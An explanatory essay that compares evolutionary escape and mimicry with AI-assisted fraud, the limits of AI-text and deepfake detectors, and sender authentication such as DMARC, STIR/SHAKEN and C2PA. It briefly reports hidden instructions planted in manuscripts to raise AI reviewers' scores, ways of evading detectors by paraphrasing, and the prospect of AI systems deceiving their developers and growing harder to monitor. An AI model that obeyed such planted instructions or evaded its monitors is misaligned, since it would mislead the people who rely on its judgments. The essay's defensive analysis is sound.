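Gilman, Nuismer and Jhwueng (2012), in *Coevolution in multidimensional trait space favours escape from parasites and pathogens*, asked how hosts survive when parasites usually evolve faster. Most earlier models gave each species one trait, but theirs allowed several. They modeled both contests where the attacker needs more of a trait than the victim, as with snakes and newts, and contests where the attacker has to match the victim, as with crossbills and pines.

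In the model, victims are more likely to escape when the contest involves more traits, because a victim can escape by pulling ahead on any one of them. According to *Multidimensional coevolution, no oscillation overthruster required* (2012), a blog summary of the paper, the researchers measured escape by how much faster the victim's traits could change than the attacker's.

As a rough illustration, suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of matching the victim on any one trait, and that the traits are independent. The chance of matching on every trait is then 59% with five traits, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty.

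Computer simulations suggested that victims have another advantage in matching contests. Natural selection favoured unusual victims, which increased the genetic variation among them. Victims had about twice as much variation as their attackers when the contest involved one trait and nearly seven times as much when it involved eight, so they could evolve faster.

Gilman said the results apply to any contest between a victim and an exploiter. According to *Escaping Parasites and Pathogens* (2012), from NIMBioS, the mathematical biology institute where Gilman worked, a predator has to find, catch and subdue its prey, and the prey can evolve a defence at each stage. A fraudster similarly has to get past a filter, convince the reader and collect the money.

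The advantage disappears if the attacker needs only one match. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes experiments with self-copying computer programs in which a parasite can infect a host if they share at least one function. A host with more functions is therefore easier to infect. If each of ten functions has an independent 10% chance of matching, the parasite succeeds about 65% of the time. A company with 1,000 employees has a similar problem with phishing, because the attacker may need only one of them to click.

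The benefit also shrinks if one change fixes several traits at once. A fraudster who gives a language model 50 genuine emails from a bank can copy the greeting, tone and layout together, so a filter that checks 20 such features does not create 20 separate obstacles.

Escape also requires the victim, or the genuine item, to be able to change. *Coevolution of exploiter specialization and victim mimicry can be cyclic and saltational* models one species copying the signals of another, which evolves more extreme signals to stay distinct. Once those signals can't become more extreme, the mimics come to match them completely. The copied species can later drift away, and the cycle starts again. People's voices change too slowly to escape imitation this way.

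### Why natural mimicry often stays imperfect

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless animal gains protection by looking like a dangerous one. Many hoverflies have yellow and black stripes like a wasp's, but anyone who looks closely can tell them apart by their shape and flight. The survival of such poor copies suggests that a closer resemblance may not always improve an animal's chances.

Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, tested how closely a copy must match the real thing. They scanned real flies and wasps, calculated forms in between, and printed them in colour. They fixed the printed insects to the lids of small dishes in a wood near Cambridge, where wild great tits came to feed. Dishes with a fly held a mealworm, and those with a wasp were empty. After three weeks, fly dishes made up 88% of the first 15 dishes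 the birds opened at each feeder.

The researchers then added the in-between forms, each with mealworms. After about ten days, the birds could tell all of them from the wasp, including forms 75% of the way from fly to wasp. To human eyes, the best of these looked more like a wasp than any living hoverfly does. Closer copies still gained more protection, because the birds left them until later.

These birds had many chances to learn, could compare the insects side by side and lost little by opening an empty dish. A wild bird that mistakes a wasp for a hoverfly may be stung. *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry* recounts experiments from 1935 in which birds that had met a wasp also avoided fairly crude imitations. *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* examines the relaxed selection hypothesis, which holds that the pressure to improve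 a copy weakens as the copy gets closer to the original and as mistakes become more harmful to the predator. A hoverfly can then survive with a rough match because a bird that checks risks being stung.

Some predators are also worse than others at spotting mimics. Taylor and colleagues showed printed insects to mantises, crab spiders and jumping spiders that they had trained to associate the wasp with a bad experience. The mantises, and apparently the crab spiders, avoided a form halfway between fly and wasp as much as they avoided the wasp. Only closer copies fooled the jumping spiders. In another test, young chickens paid most attention to colour, then to size, and much less to pattern and shape. A mimic with the right colour may therefore gain little from improving its stripes.

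McLean and Herberstein (2021), in *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, studied spiders and insects that imitate ants. They recorded how the animals walked and trained two computer programs to sort them into ants and prey, as a predator would. The program trained on ants, mimics and other animals classified 74% of the mimics as prey. To represent a predator that had avoided anything doubtful, the second program was trained only on ants and animals that looked nothing like them, and it classified 56% of the mimics as prey.

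The study also simulated predators that learn from what they attack. Experienced predators attacked more than 70% of mimics when mimics made up a third of all prey, but 58% when mimics made up 5%. Rare mimics were safer because predators had less opportunity to learn about them. Similarly, someone who gets one call with a cloned voice in ten years has little opportunity to learn to recognize one.

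Accurate copying may also have growing drawbacks or run into bodily limits, which *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* gives as reasons why escalation cannot always continue. For example, a spider shaped like an ant still has to catch food and carry eggs. McLean and Herberstein found no sign of a trade-off between accuracy in walking and accuracy in body shape, but they did not measure other disadvantages of mimicry.

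An expert can distinguish most hoverflies from wasps almost perfectly, so they are poor forgeries by the standard of the AUROC limit. But that limit applies to the best possible detector, and hoverflies survive because the predators they face are usually much worse at telling them from wasps. A fraudulent email has the same advantage when its reader is busy. In the university phishing experiment, even emails written by small language models got clicks.

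### Traces a forger can drop and features a fraudster must keep

AI-authorship detectors check for signs that a machine wrote a text, such as predictable wording, while fraud detectors check for signs that a message is an attempt to steal. A person can write a fake invoice, and a chatbot can write a genuine one. As more honest people use AI to write, AI authorship becomes weaker evidence of fraud.

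Fraudsters do not need the signs of machine writing, so they lose almost nothing by removing them. In a test by Sadasivan and colleagues, paraphrasing AI text cut a statistical detector's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.252. Guessing would score 0.5, so the detector now usually rated the AI text as more human than the human text. A detector trained on examples declined less, but the share of AI text it caught at a 1% false positive rate still fell from 100% to 60%.

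A stronger paraphrasing model took about 36 seconds to rewrite a passage of about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) five times. Human raters judged that 70% of its paraphrases changed the meaning slightly or not at all, and that 89% had good grammar. A careful author might reject many of these paraphrases, but a fraudster can accept some flaws or generate another version.

Other features are part of the fraud itself. A fraudulent message needs a way to reach the victim, something for the victim to do and somewhere for the money or password to go. Examining more features cannot reduce the total variation distance (TV) between fraudulent and genuine messages, so if the TV for the request alone is 0.9, the TV for the whole message is at least 0.9, however good the imitation of the writing style is.

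Suppose 1% of genuine emails from a company's suppliers request payment into a new bank account, while every payment-fraud email does. On this feature alone, the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and fraudulent emails is 0.99. The detector needs only to check for a new account number, regardless of who or what wrote the email.

A high TV does not remove the base-rate problem. If one supplier email in 10,000 is fraudulent, the company will see about 100 honest changes of account for each fraud, so it cannot block them all. It can instead phone the supplier about each change, using a number it already has. At ten minutes a call, that takes about 17 hours per fraud, while the average reported loss from business email compromise in 2025 was $123,000.

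As spammers learned to disguise their words, engineers designed spam filters to use features that were harder to hide, starting with the address of the sending computer. These features differ in how easily a spammer can replace them.

| Feature | What a spammer has to do to replace it |
|---|---|
| Wording | Pay a language model about 0.17 cents per message |
| Sending computer | Rent an infected one, in at least one case for $3 a month |
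| Web address | Register a new one, which is cheap |
| Bank that accepts card payments | Find one of the few willing to take the business |

A filter that can examine only the wording therefore relies on the feature that spammers can replace most easily. The SpamAssassin tests fit this pattern, since rewording worked far better when the filter had only basic headers to examine, although the tests compared different sets of messages.

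Fraudsters can still disguise or move the features their scams need. If they break into a supplier's real email account, the sending address is genuine. They can begin with a harmless question and ask for payment days later by phone, where an email filter cannot detect it. They can also ask for gift cards or cryptocurrency instead of a bank transfer. Each change takes work and may make the request more unusual, but it can defeat a detector that covers only one channel. The defender may need to combine information from the email provider, the phone company and the bank.

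Some deception has few features of this kind. Fake reviews at least have to praise the same product, so a website can look for a sudden burst of them. A student who hands in an AI-written essay does not need a link, a payment or a suspicious address. The teacher may have only one text, and the student can paraphrase it first.

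## How well AI-made text, images and voices are detected now

Email providers can count the spam they block, but they cannot check whether a person or a language model wrote it. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), from two universities and the email security company Barracuda, ran three detectors of AI text on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the researchers counted a false positive whenever a detector flagged one of these. They also generated malicious emails with language models to measure how many the detectors missed.

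All three detectors flagged a growing share of the mail after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise of them, Hao and colleagues estimated that language models wrote at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages by April 2025.

The estimate is a minimum because detectors miss some AI text. If a detector flags a proportion *q* of the mail, catches a proportion *d* of AI text and has a false positive rate of *f*, the true AI share is (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). If a detector flagged 51% of the mail, caught 80% of AI text and wrongly flagged 1% of human text, the true share would be about 63%.

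### What criminals use the models for

Criminals seem to use AI mainly to improve their writing. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the AI-written emails were better written than the human-written ones but conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded copies of the same message, which suggests that senders were testing which wording got past filters or drew more clicks. Hao said in Wang (2025), *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that the better writing makes spam harder to detect.

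The study covers only emails that Barracuda detected, so it cannot show how much harder AI-written ones are to catch. If they get past Barracuda more often than human-written ones, the study understates their share. For example, if Barracuda catches 90% of human-written business email compromise messages but 60% of AI-written ones, and AI wrote 14% of the messages it caught, then AI wrote about 20% of those that criminals sent. If AI-written messages were easier to catch, the study would overstate their share.

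Kaspersky's estimates of spam's share of email did not rise as AI writing spread. The two companies monitor different mail, but if both are roughly right, language models have mostly replaced other ways of writing spam without adding much more of it.

A filter has to identify attacks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026) reports a test of five language models on this task. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model, caught 97.25% of phishing emails in the larger of two test sets, with no false positives. The models did much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked its purpose. Teachers, journal editors and review websites have a harder task, because they often have to detect AI authorship itself.

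### Text detectors on ordinary writing

A detector's accuracy means little without its false positive rate, because a detector that flags everything will catch all AI-made content. Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including news articles, reviews, novels and CVs. They also had four language models from 2024 or 2025 write a matching text for each. The table shows the results when each detector flagged every text that scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

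| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa, a free detector trained on GPT-2 text | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The commercial detectors did far better than the free one, which flagged nearly every human text as AI. Short texts were harder to classify, and Pangram's false positive rate rose to 2.5% on human-written restaurant reviews of under 50 words. The researchers also ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a commercial program that rewrites AI text to look human. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones.

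Even with no false positives in 1,992 texts, the true rate could still be about 0.15%, or one in 670. Larger tests have since supported a low rate. Pangram 4, a later version, flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages that *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used as human-written controls. Pangram 4 caught 71% of AI text in languages other than English, twice as much as a free detector but much less than Jabarian and Imas found for English.

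Thorat and Caines made the task harder by giving language models human texts to imitate. Of the nine existing detectors they tested, three of the best four had an AUROC of 0.93 or more. But AUROC averages performance over all false positive rates, including those no school would accept. On tweets, eight of the nine detectors caught at most half of the AI texts when limited to wrongly flagging 5% of the human ones.

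A detector's false positive rate on one set of texts may not hold for another. Thorat and Caines set the cutoff for the better of their own essay detectors to give 1% false positives on familiar essays, but it wrongly flagged 3% of the human-written essays from other collections. They give the example of Vanderbilt University, which sent 75,000 student papers to the plagiarism checker Turnitin in 2022. At a 3% rate, a university checking that many papers would wrongly flag more than 2,200 a year.

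### What a new model does to a detector

The models that write AI text change every few months. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) measured how each change affects detection. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts that a leading journal had published between 2009 and 2018. They then trained detectors on different sets of rewrites and set every cutoff to flag 1% of the human-written abstracts.

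| What the detector had learned from | Rewrites caught |
|---|---|
| The same model version that it was checking | 99.9% (median of 23 versions) |
| Only earlier versions from the same company, in 18 of 20 cases | 95.4% (median) |
| Only earlier versions, when checking GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| Only earlier versions, when checking Meta's Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |

Most new generator versions did not seriously weaken detection, so a detector's makers could often have gone months without retraining it. But two releases made detectors nearly useless until someone retrained them. The time *T* between new evasions was long on average but very uneven, and evasions could arise without anyone trying to evade detection.

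Both failures came with the models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. Nakajima and Mizuno found that the more two versions differed in how often they used each word, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other. The rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. A detector's makers could get an early warning by collecting sample texts from a new model on the day of its release and checking its vocabulary.

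Detectors trained on the three latest OpenAI versions also failed on an older model, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Guerra and colleagues found a similar pattern in spam, where the newest filter release was not always the best at catching older tricks. Journals need to detect text from both old and new models, because authors use both at the same time.

Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways to detect rewrites from all 23 model versions. They first ran 23 separate detectors and flagged an abstract if any one of them did. This caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

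They then tested Pangram, which some journals and conferences use. It flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts and missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the test. Its miss rates for the other versions were in between. Pangram replaced the tested version of its detector on 30 September 2026, soon after the test, so the current version may do better. The test covered abstracts from one journal, and the models rewrote human work instead of writing their own, which may make detection harder than in the tests on whole essays or articles.

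General-purpose language models may become the next tools for detecting AI-made text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the best models now match specially trained detectors and have false positive rates near zero. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with Sol, an OpenAI model, and $376 with Pangram 4.1. Openly available models did significantly worse. If this ability carries over to text from newly released models, defenders would not have to wait for a trained detector to be updated.

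### Models that imitate one writer

A fraudster may want to write like one particular person. In *Beating the Style Detector*, Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026) used short personal texts, such as thank-you letters and wedding vows, written by 81 people. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each received one sample of a person's writing and wrote new texts in that style. The researchers compared these with texts by an older model, o4-mini, which had not seen a sample, and with versions of the o4-mini texts that the people had edited to sound more like themselves.

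They then trained a simple detector for each kind of text and tested it only on writers not in its training data. The last column gives the catch rate at 1% false positives, calculated from each AUROC. The calculation assumes that the scores follow bell curves of equal width, so the rates are only a rough guide.

| Source of the text | AUROC | AUROC using only the length | Caught at 1% false positives |
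|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no sample | 0.999 | 0.818 | 98% |
| o4-mini, edited by the person | 0.971 | 0.565 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with a sample | 0.952 | 0.517 | 51% |
| GPT-5.5, with a sample | 0.931 | 0.880 | 41% |

Detection scores fell from 0.999 to 0.931 with the newer models, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. At a false positive rate that a school might accept, even this drop could mean missing more than half of the AI texts instead of one in fifty.

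The detector identified GPT-5.5's texts mostly by their length, which a fraudster could easily change. For Claude Opus 4.7, length was almost useless and the detector relied on style. We can't tell how much of the decline comes from the newer models being better and how much from the writing sample, because o4-mini never received one. The comparison also included only 162 human texts.

### Who is wrongly flagged

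In 2023, researchers ran seven early detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English exam. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors flagged more than half of these essays as AI-written, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors at the time relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. People with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably, as language models do. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the word choice in the exam essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

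Turnitin replied that its detector treated native and non-native writers significantly differently only on texts under 300 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), which reports this reply, also mentions anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writing styles for AI. *Style as a Confound* (2026) cautions that high scores for non-native writers may partly reflect their subject, their field's conventions or personal habits. Pangram's results on old abstracts and web pages suggest that the best detectors now make far fewer mistakes of this kind. But an average over 5,000 published abstracts, which editors have checked, could hide a higher error rate for a particular group of students.

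People who had some help from AI are now probably the largest group at risk from AI-text detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) compared abstracts before and after a language model had lightly edited them. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After light editing, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures after editing were 80% and 49%.

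Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the rules. AI did change the text, so a flag for any AI use is correct. But many journals let authors use AI to correct their English, and an editor who read the flag as a sign of ghostwriting would wrongly accuse an author who had done only that. Pangram has a separate label for AI-assisted text, which helps only if the people reading the result treat the labels differently.

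*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) shows how much a detector's false positive rate can depend on which results count as a detection. When the researchers counted only the label "AI", Pangram and GPTZero had very low false positive rates on college application essays from before ChatGPT. Also counting "mixed" texts and accepting less confident results raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold. Applicants submit several essays, which increases their risk of a false flag. At a rate of 0.5% per essay, someone who submitted five would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one.

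Outside such tests, nobody knows which texts are AI-written, and detectors often disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared detectors on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second group AI or mixed.

### Images, video and voices

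Detectors of fake images, video and audio have often scored well on test collections made by researchers and badly on material circulating online. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The AUROC of the leading free detectors was lower than on earlier test collections by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A drop of that size would take a detector that started near 1 close to 0.5, the score for random guessing.

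Commercial detectors did better, as did free ones that the researchers had trained further on the new material, but neither matched trained forensic analysts. Most earlier collections contained the output of older generators, so the detectors had learned traces that newer generators no longer leave. Spam filters likewise did worse on mail only a few weeks newer than their training data. Files that circulate online have also usually been compressed, cropped or re-recorded, which can erase faint traces. The clips are now about two years old, so the exact figures don't describe today's generators or detectors.

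### People without a detector

Most people who hear a cloned voice have no detector and have to rely on their own judgment. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that people's average accuracy was about 56%, where guessing gives 50%. People did slightly better on audio (62%) than on video (57%) or images (53%), but the uncertainty was large enough that none of these was clearly better than guessing.

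Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested whether AI voices could pass as human and as a particular person. Listeners thought that a clone and a recording of the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time. The listeners knew that some of the voices were fake, but someone who gets a call that sounds like it's from a distressed relative usually has no such warning.

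AI-written text is no easier to detect. In the summer of 2023, researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted AI-written exam answers, and according to Thorat and Caines, the markers failed to detect 94% of them. The AI answers generally got higher marks than the students' own. In another experiment they cite, people correctly judged whether product reviews were fake about 55% of the time, while a trained detector was right 96% of the time.

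Practice appears to help people recognise AI text. Fortune reports that heavy users of AI writing tools recognise it accurately, and that a panel of them can beat automated detectors. This fits the finding that simulated predators learned to recognise mimics only when they met enough of them. But few people have this skill, and a phishing victim has to judge a message in seconds. In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, even university staff with regular phishing training clicked on the AI's personalised emails.

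### Scientific papers and peer review

Researchers can study both sides of the contest in scientific publishing, because papers, policies and some reviews are public. Authors use AI to write papers, and journals and conferences try to judge those papers, sometimes also with AI. Nakajima and Mizuno cite estimates that language models had altered up to 22% of computer science papers by September 2024. The estimate for biomedical abstracts that year was at least 13.5%. Many authors only want better English, so most of this use is not deceptive, but some journals require authors to disclose it and few authors do.

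*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 230 publications and institutional records and describes how changes in paper writing and reviewing put pressure on each other. AI makes papers quicker to write, so conferences receive more submissions than their human reviewers can handle. Some conferences have responded by using AI to help review papers, including in a large trial at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. Authors can then adapt to the AI reviewers. Researchers have found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in public manuscripts, and in controlled studies such instructions have raised a paper's score without improving its evidence. Conferences have responded with new rules, detectors and checks.

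NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, ran Pangram on every submission to one section of its 2026 programme and rejected 178 of about 970 (18.4%) without review. At the false positive rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured, Pangram would wrongly flag less than one paper on average even if people had written all 970 without AI. The number of honest authors affected therefore depends almost entirely on how the conference treated papers that people wrote and AI edited.

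Wang and colleagues call a sequence an arms race only if one side acts, the other responds, and the response changes the first side's incentives enough to prompt further adaptation. They found strong evidence for each of the early steps, but little direct evidence on what people who submit papers do after a conference introduces a defence, and less on the long-term effects. Few studies follow a whole sequence. Biologists can revive frozen bacteria, and Guerra and colleagues had twelve years of stored spam, but AI screening of papers is only a few years old.

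More data may not show whether authors are adapting to the screening, because an ordinary change of model can look like evasion. An author might switch from GPT-5 to Muse-Glimmer only because the newer model was cheaper, but the switch would cut the chance that Pangram flagged a rewritten abstract from 93.5% to about 20%. To show adaptation, researchers would have to compare conferences that screen with similar ones that do not, over the same months.

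### AI systems that deceive

In all these cases a person uses AI to deceive others. AI systems may also come to deceive their developers or users, in which case the detector is whoever monitors the system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

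## Proving who sent a message instead of judging its content

Authentication lets a bank attach proof of identity to its emails, so that a receiving server can refuse any message that uses the bank's address without that proof. The check does not depend on how well a fraudster writes.

Early attempts to add proof of identity to email mostly failed. Standards such as PGP and S/MIME identified individuals, who had to obtain and manage their own certificates, and few did. Later standards identify the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, so a company can set them up once for all its staff.

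### One email, step by step

Suppose that Northbank, an invented bank, emails a customer who uses Gmail. The bank has already published three records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that computers use to look up domains:

- The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) record lists the computers allowed to send mail for the bank's domain.
- The DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) record holds a public key, which anyone can use to check the bank's signature.
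- The DMARC record (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) tells receivers what to do with mail that fails the checks.

The email then goes through these steps:

1. The bank's server calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the message body. It signs the hash together with the From line and some other headers, using a private key that only the bank holds, and adds the signature to the message.
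2. Gmail's server finds the domain in the return address, a line that most readers never see, and checks whether that domain's SPF record lists the computer delivering the message.
3. Gmail's server fetches the public key, recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If anyone has altered the text on the way, the check fails.
4. For DMARC, the server compares the domain in the From line with the domains that passed SPF and DKIM. At least one has to match.
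5. If neither matches, the server consults the bank's policy. "None" asks it to take no special action, "quarantine" to treat the message as suspicious, and "reject" to refuse it.

Without step 4, a fraudster could pass the first two checks by using his own domain. He could put that domain in the return address, list his own computer in its SPF record and sign with his own key, while the From line showed the bank's address.

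| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real email, sent directly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Real email, forwarded from the customer's old address | Usually fails | Pass | Pass |
| Real email, sent through a mailing list that adds a footer | No match | Fail | Fail |
| Forgery with the bank's address in the From line | Pass, for the fraudster's domain | Pass, for the fraudster's domain | Fail |
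| Fraud from a look-alike domain | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fraud from a bank employee's stolen account | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The third row is a false positive, which is one reason many domain owners hesitate to choose "reject". Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* exempts forwarded and mailing list messages from the matching requirement. It also describes a DMARC failure as one of several factors in deciding what happens to a message, although Gmail generally follows the sender's policy.

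### Why a signature is hard to forge

An example with tiny numbers shows how RSA, the method behind most DKIM signatures, works. The bank picks two secret prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. It uses the two primes to work out a private number, 7. To sign a hash of 4, it raises 4 to the power of 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. A receiver raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash.

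A forger who wants to sign a different message needs the 7, and the known ways of finding it amount to splitting 33 into 3 and 11. That is easy with 33, but a real key is usually 2,048 bits long, or 617 digits, and nobody has found a practical way to factor a number that size on an ordinary computer.

Signing a message takes the bank around a thousandth of a second. Doubling the bank's key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes signing about eight times as much work, but it makes forging a signature about a billion times as much work, according to the standard formula for the best known factoring method. Makers of spam filters have no similar advantage, and a spammer can often undo their improvements for a fraction of a cent.

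Every recipient can see the bank's signature, but a forger can't copy it onto another message because it is valid only for the one it came with. He can resend the whole signed message to new people, since the signature does not cover the list of recipients, but he can't change what the message says.

All this depends on an assumption that nobody has proved, which is that no fast way of factoring exists.

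### Spammers signed first

Microsoft released SenderID, a standard similar to SPF, in 2004. At first spammers used it more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and published the right records, which correctly showed that their spam came from those domains. By 2007 almost 40% of legitimate mail complied with SenderID.

The engineers who promoted these standards expected them to help filters, not to stop spam directly. Many filters keep a list of trusted senders, and without authentication a spammer can forge an address that is probably on it, such as a large shop's. Authentication also lets a filter build a reputation for each domain, because spammers can no longer send mail in its name.

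Google made authentication compulsory in stages. In 2022 it began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail addresses, and the number of unauthenticated messages that users received fell by 75%, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023). Since February 2024, anyone who sends about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts has needed SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record. A sender who reaches that number even once is permanently classed as a bulk sender.

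Google enforced the rules gradually. HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection* describes how senders first got temporary errors on a small portion of their mail, and how Google gradually began rejecting mail from April 2024. Google tightened enforcement again in November 2025 and now temporarily or permanently rejects mail that breaks the rules.

Valimail, a company that sells email authentication services, reports Google's figures for 2024 in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and senders sent 265 billion fewer of them that year. If the two figures cover the same period, the number of unauthenticated messages fell from about 410 billion to about 140 billion.

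These figures do not measure fraud, because an honest newsletter that starts signing its mail counts towards the fall just as a blocked forgery does. Kumaran reported that Gmail blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day in 2023, so even if all 265 billion missing messages had been spam, they would equal only about 5% of what Gmail blocked that year.

The main benefit may be that missing proof becomes more suspicious as more honest senders provide it. Suppose one in 1,000 messages using a company's address is forged, and no forgery carries valid proof.

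| Share of genuine messages with proof | Share of messages without proof that are forged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |

Partial adoption therefore achieves little. At 50% adoption, a receiver who refused every message without proof of its sender would block 500 honest messages for each forgery, compared with only one at 99.9%. This may be why a large provider had to force the change, since one sender's adoption makes little difference to what a receiver can safely refuse.

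Many senders have done only the minimum. Google accepts a DMARC policy of "none", and Valimail reports that most email marketers chose it in their rush to comply. That policy gives other receivers no instruction to block mail that forges those companies' addresses.

### What a valid signature leaves open

DMARC protects one exact domain. A fraudster imitating Northbank can register a domain that differs by a letter or an added word, as the attacker with the fake Siemens invoice did, and pass every check. Many mail programs show the sender's name more prominently than the address, and anyone can type "Northbank Security" as that name.

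Stolen accounts are an even harder problem, because the real company's server signs the fraudster's message. The same thing happens when criminals misuse a real service, as they did with OpenAI's team invitations.

A first email from a genuine supplier and a first email from a fraudster can both carry valid signatures from domains the recipient has never dealt with. The filter then has to go back to judging content or wait for the domain to earn a reputation. Google asks bulk senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For a sender of 5,000 messages, 15 complaints would reach the upper limit. A fraudster who sends ten careful messages from each new domain will never build a reputation for the filter to use.

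The bulk-sender rules also leave out the targets of business email compromise, the costliest email fraud. They cover mail to personal Gmail accounts, but Google states that they do not apply to mail sent to Google Workspace, the version that companies use. Reported losses from this fraud were no lower in 2025 than before the rules. Even if the rules covered companies, we should not expect DMARC to do much, because the fraud often uses a stolen or look-alike address.

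### Telephone calls

Telephone companies have their own system, a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company signs the number that will appear on the recipient's screen and states how much it knows:

- Level A means that it knows the customer and that the customer may use this number.
- Level B means that it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number.
- Level C means only that it knows where the call entered its network.

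The recipient's phone company checks the signature and may show a tick or use the result to block calls. The US Federal Communications Commission required large carriers to adopt the system by the end of June 2021.

The signature travels only over internet-based networks, so a call loses it if it crosses an older type of line on the way. Fewer than half of calls in the United States still had a signature on arrival in 2024. By the reasoning in the table above, a recipient can conclude almost nothing from a missing signature, because most honest calls lack one too.

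YouMail, a company that blocks unwanted calls, estimated that Americans received 45.9 billion automated calls in 2020 and 52.8 billion in 2024. These totals include wanted calls such as appointment reminders, and the number might have risen further without the standards. But there is no sign of a steep fall like the one Google reported for unauthenticated email. Callers can buy real numbers cheaply and get valid signatures for them.

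STIR/SHAKEN can't help much against a cloned voice. If a scammer calls from an unfamiliar number, says in a daughter's voice that she has lost her phone, and asks for money, the call's signature may be valid for that number. A family's secret word works better because it identifies the person instead of the phone number.

### Signed records for pictures and video

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for signing images, video and sound. A camera or an AI tool writes a short record of how and when it made the file, adds a hash of the content, and signs both. An editing program that supports the standard adds a signed record of each set of changes. A viewer can check the signatures and read the file's history.

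Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach such a record to every photo, and OpenAI attaches one to its AI-made images and videos. Adoption elsewhere is patchy, and taking a screenshot or uploading to a website that strips extra data removes the record. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave users any notice that it was artificial. As with phone calls, a missing signature is therefore currently little help in judging where a picture came from.

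A valid record can also accompany a misleading image. Someone can display a fake picture on a good screen and photograph it, and the camera will correctly sign the photograph. Nikon suspended its signing service in 2025 and cancelled the certificates it had issued after a user got a Z6III to sign an image from a different camera. The camera's software had signed an image it should not have, though the signature's cryptography was not broken.

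### Watermarks

AI companies can also put a mark in the content itself, where it survives a screenshot or copying and pasting. In text, the mark is a slight bias in word choice. A secret key splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, differently at each position, and the model favours green words when several words would do. Someone with the key can then check for the mark by counting the green words.

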